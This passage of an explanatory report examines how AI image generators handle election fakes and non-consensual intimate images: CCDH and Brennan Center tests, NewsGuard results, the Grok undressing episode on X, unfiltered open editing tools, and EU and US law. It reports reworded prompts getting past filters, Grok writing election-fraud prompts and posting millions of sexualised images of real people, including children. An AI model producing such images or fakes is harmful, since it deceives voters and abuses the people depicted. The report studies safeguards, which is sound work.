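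The services also differed in what they blocked. GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures and Gemini 34.8%. Both were strictest with sexual pictures, for which developers have had good detectors for years. These results are for 2025 models, which predate OpenAI's joint analysis of uploads and prompts.

The Qwen service shows the opposite pattern to the other two. It blocked about 12% of edits to unsafe pictures and 2% of edits to safe ones, and the instruction made little difference. These figures look much more like the result of a weak picture filter than of the basic text filter that Yang and colleagues suggest. The researchers also ran the underlying open model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, on their own computers, and it carried out all 5,940 edits. The software around the model therefore did all of the service's blocking. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that such software offers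 no lasting protection once a model's weights are public.

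## Tests of real misuse: election fakes and intimate images

Benchmarks such as UniSAFE cover many harms, using prompts that researchers or AI models wrote. Other tests examine popular products and focus on two kinds of images that people already make to harm others: election fakes and sexual images of real people who did not consent.

A tool can produce such a picture because the provider's policy permits it, because a filter meant to stop it fails, or because the tool has no filter. These cases need different remedies, since a better classifier won't block a picture that the policy permits.

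### The 2024 presidential election

Before the 2024 US presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, tested four image tools: ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator, which both used DALL-E 3; DreamStudio, Stability AI's own website for Stable Diffusion; and Midjourney, a commercial generator. The researchers wrote 40 prompts and ran each one on all four tools, for a total of 160 test runs. Half of the prompts asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as Trump in a jail cell, and half asked for scenes that suggested election fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster.

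In the first round of each run, the researchers tried the plain prompt, and in the second they tried reworded versions meant to get past the safeguards. They counted a failure if either round produced a picture that matched the prompt and that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading. The candidate figures for DreamStudio and for all tools together are calculated from the other results.

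| Tool | Voting prompts | Candidate prompts | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 55% | 0% | 28% |
| All four | 59% | 24% | 41% |

The two services built on DALL-E 3 blocked every picture of a candidate but failed to block scenes of fraud or intimidation more than half the time. OpenAI's safeguards for public figures relied partly on lists of names, which can't flag a prompt that names no one, such as a request for a dumpster full of ballots.

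ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic fakes from plain prompts but 11 from reworded ones. Its filters were therefore much less effective against people willing to keep trying, as most people who set out to deceive voters presumably are.

Image Creator and DreamStudio had similar overall rates for different reasons. Image Creator's filter failed on one kind of prompt. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its score improved because many of its pictures contained errors that made them look unreal. A model that made fewer such errors would have scored worse with the same weak safeguards.

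Midjourney's policy allowed pictures of politicians but banned making pictures to influence an election. A filter can hardly enforce such a rule, because the user's purpose does not appear in the prompt or the picture. CCDH is inconsistent about whether the voting scenes broke the rules. It writes in one place that they did not appear to violate the platforms' policies, which would mean the filters had not failed, and in another that the tools failed to enforce those policies.

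People were already making such pictures. On Midjourney's public server, CCDH found users' prompts for a paparazzi photograph of Trump's arrest and a picture of Biden handing money to Israel's prime minister. It also reported that fact-checking notes on the social network X that mentioned AI had grown by an average of 130% a month over about a year. The growth can't have been steady, since twelve months at that rate would have multiplied the notes about 22,000 times. A few erratic months probably pulled the average up.

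### The 2026 midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, studied AI and election falsehoods between February and August 2026. It repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections on 3 November. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds.

The researchers began with text, posing to six chatbots as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories. They made false claims, for example that voting machines are rigged or that noncitizens vote in large numbers. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with whoever is asking. But half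 of the six chatbots' answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, then added that workers count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

For the image tests, the researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most declined because the request would spread disinformation. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them and added, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." In later runs Grok left out the remark but still wrote the prompts. The company's rules did not cover the request, so no filter had failed.

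All six image generators in the spring test produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing a drop box with mail ballots, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Some tools quietly changed an incriminating detail instead of refusing. Runway, which makes pictures and video, produced a requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed thinks such substitutions are too easy to reverse and suggests that refusing outright is sometimes better.

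Results in October were mixed. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies, evidently OpenAI. The details in the table come from Ahmed and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Tool | First tests | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
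| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Convincing fakes | Little change |

These before-and-after examples show that safeguards changed, but not how often each tool fails, so they can't rank the companies.

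OpenAI also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first tests, the slower version, which reasons before it answers, refused to make a fake government memo that the faster one produced. In October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused. A cartoon is a sensible compromise because the user gets a picture that nobody will mistake for evidence. But it doesn't help a film-maker or teacher who needs a realistic scene, and the published results do not show how often ChatGPT now turns harmless election pictures into cartoons.

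### Fraud scenes and candidates

Less than a week after the Brennan Center praised ChatGPT, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, got a much worse result in its own test. It reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced false pictures of midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center's prompts were about election fraud and NewsGuard's were about candidates. In 2024 ChatGPT refused to depict any of the candidates but often produced images of election fraud. By October 2026 it had apparently become strict about fraud and lenient about candidates. OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to allow images of adult public figures explains at least part of this change.

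NewsGuard's 80% is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, in which the stronger model showed an unsafe picture for 0.35% of political prompts. The rate was still only 1.64% in the category that includes fake pictures of real people. Different prompts could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The two tests probably count different things as failures. NewsGuard counts a false and embarrassing picture of a candidate as a failure, while a grader applying OpenAI's policy might pass it as satire.

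Other companies besides OpenAI are also allowing more. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) described how AI video platforms were normalizing fakes of public figures, which had been off-limits for years. A total ban is unattractive because it would also cover cases like the article's opening example, in which Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, used AI in his own advertisement to show himself driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper.

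NewsGuard's tests of other tools suggest that a generator's willingness to illustrate false news depends heavily on the company behind it. In an early comparison, NewsGuard gave three generators the same 20 false news claims. Grok illustrated 16 of them, Midjourney illustrated 9, and DALL-E illustrated 2. NewsGuard later gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims from October and November 2025, and it illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. A tool that refused even a tenth of such requests would have less than a 5% chance of illustrating all 30. Google's safeguards against such pictures were therefore either very weak or not meant to stop them. Google's published policies for the model do not mention deceptive pictures, which suggests that the safeguards were not meant to stop them.

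### Why chatbots reject a claim and still draw it

The text and image results in the Brennan Center's study differed sharply, but so did the tasks. The researchers asked chatbots whether a false claim was true, but asked image generators to create false evidence. The closest match in text was the request for 100 prompts, which most chatbots declined. Every image generator produced fakes, so a gap remains even in this closer comparison.

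One cause is that a written claim can be false by itself, while a picture usually becomes deceptive only when somebody presents it as evidence. A chatbot can use facts from its training to rebut the false claim that voting machines are rigged. But a prompt for a picture of a man feeding envelopes into a drop box contains no claim to rebut, so the filter has to guess what the user will do with the picture.

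When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5, the model itself made most of the text refusals, but the system around it made all the picture refusals. A company that has thoroughly trained its chatbot to handle election falsehoods still has to write a separate rule for pictures and build filters to enforce it.

The Brennan Center showed its fake election pictures to chatbots, which voters might use to spot fakes. Most identified the pictures as real, including ones they had generated themselves, and some credited a picture to a real photographer. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires AI companies to attach provenance data to the pictures they generate and to offer free detection tools. The chatbots failed again in a repeat test after the law took effect. The law does not require marks that other companies' tools can read.

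The tests show what the tools will make, but none measured whether fakes reached voters, and they provide little evidence of how many votes, if any, such pictures changed. NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes, but that count includes claims that had nothing to do with AI.

### Grok on X

Grok has a public account on X, which Musk also owns. A user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it usually refused to draw nudes but would put people in revealing clothes. Its safeguards therefore didn't stop users from putting strangers in bikinis.

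On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The victims included influencers, actresses and ordinary users.

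Two groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had made about 4.62 million pictures in that period, so the estimate for all of them is

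4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

The standard error of the 65% share is

√( 0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000 ) = 0.0034

or about a third of a percentage point. Chance in drawing the sample therefore puts the total off by only about 30,000 either way. The gap of 1.2 million between the two estimates comes from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and treated underwear and swimwear as sexualised.

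CCDH's sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 over eleven days. This estimate is less precise because it rests on far fewer images. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging a person's age.

Both totals must include some pictures of people who asked for them, as Musk presumably did, or of people who do not exist, so neither is a count of images made without consent. But both cover only what Grok posted publicly and leave out images people made privately on its app and website.

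The scale was new even for this kind of abuse. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were explicit, so their number isn't directly comparable with the number of pictures of people in swimwear. But making them took some skill and a visit to a specialist site, whereas Grok users only had to reply to the victim's own photograph. Staying off X didn't protect people either, because others could post pictures of them, as Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS in an interview about the episode.

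### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Futurism objected that these users could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that around half of 20,000 pictures from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, so most of the fall came before or just as X announced the wider rule. Unannounced changes to the filters, the switch to paying users or fading interest in the trend may explain the fall. In any case, the company could reduce these pictures sharply within two weeks once it wanted to, which suggests that there were so many mainly because of a permissive policy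 rather than a technical difficulty.

After the new rule, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, according to Conger and colleagues. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

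Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States quickly opened investigations, and France widened an existing inquiry into X to include deepfakes. India's technology ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content and punish the users responsible. In Brazil, a legislator asked prosecutors to have Grok suspended. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked all of X, according to Futurism, or only Grok, according to other reports. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a lawsuit alleging negligence over explicit deepfakes of herself.

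Five months later, in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the magazine WIRED had found sexualised fakes of prominent women still on the platform. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, which does little about the other fakes. The company had already promised to crack down on such pictures, so the problem had shifted from the written policy to its enforcement.

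Stricter companies have filter failures too. In October 2026 researchers also got past the filters of OpenAI and Google.

### Editing tools without a filter

In July 2026, AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven produced a fake nude from a basic request. With such a small sample, this result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 40% to 97%, but it still means that a person without technical skill could easily find such a tool.

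Most of these tools complied with basic requests, which even a simple prompt filter should recognise. This suggests that they had no working filter. Filters on open models are optional, and Alibaba's open editing model also blocked nothing when Yang and colleagues ran it themselves.

A site like Hugging Face can do more to limit misuse than the developer of a downloaded model. It can take down pages, and it can require the makers of tools that run on its servers to add filters. It cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

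### The EU ban

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July, added these apps to the Act's short list of prohibited practices. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without that person's consent.

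The ban applies to providers, which put AI systems on the EU market, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. A provider breaks it by offering a system made for such pictures, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks it by using a system to make them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

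The Act does not apply to purely personal use, so national criminal law has to cover cases such as a man making a fake nude of a former partner at home. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such pictures where they are likely to cause serious harm.

For a hosted service, the duty to take reasonable measures could mean any mixture of filtered training data, safety alignment, prompt filters and output filters. A service that lets users upload photographs of strangers but checks only the text prompt would have a weak case that it had met this duty.

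The ban also applies to open models, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover its prohibitions. A company that runs an editing app on open weights is responsible for that app, whoever trained the model. It is less clear whether a developer who publishes only the weights is responsible, since the Act distinguishes a model from a complete system with an interface. It is also unclear whether a filter that any user can delete counts as a reasonable measure. If so, the ban will change little for open models. Otherwise, developers may have to keep certain abilities out of the weights themselves, though fine-tuning can restore them.

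Critics complain, with some justification, that the standard is vague. ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed an unsafe picture for about 0.5% of OpenAI's difficult sexual prompts, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced one for 47% of the sexual prompts used by Ying and colleagues. Most people would call the first model's safeguards reasonable and the second's inadequate, though the tests differ. But a provider whose rate is 5% can't tell whether its safeguards count as "reasonable". The European Commission issues guidance on the Act's prohibitions, which helps companies understand what regulators expect, but it isn't binding and the final decision rests with the courts. A fixed limit would be clearer but hard to set fairly, because a model's rate can double when the prompts or the judge change.

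A flexible standard at least handles the clearest cases well. A provider can hardly argue that it took reasonable measures if it has no filter, like the makers of several tools in AI Forensics' July test, or if its policy permits undressing real people.

Yet the ban would probably not have stopped most of what Grok posted in January. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not show her intimate parts, so it seems to fall outside the definition unless the pose is sexually explicit. Many of the pictures CCDH counted were sexualised only in this weaker sense. The victims of these pictures still depend on privacy law, the rules for large platforms and each company's own policy.

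### Removal under US law

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are real photographs or realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required social networks and similar platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

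The removal duty applies whether the generator had a permissive policy, a broken filter or no filter. No rule about generators can reliably prevent pictures from an anonymous copy of Stable Diffusion, but removal works for those too. The duty came too late for the flood of pictures on X in January.

Its weakness is that the victim has to discover the picture, identify it to the platform and sign a request, and by then thousands of people may have seen it. Grok posted sexualised images of women at a rate of about 200,000 a day, far more than any system of individual requests could handle. The legal definition is also based largely on nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini pictures fall outside it, as they probably do in the EU. Civil liberties groups worry that a platform facing a 48-hour deadline may delete lawful material without checking, and the Act has no procedure for the person who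 posted a picture to contest a request.

The duty also begins only after someone publishes a picture, so platforms can't remove a fake that its maker keeps on a phone or shows around a school without posting it.
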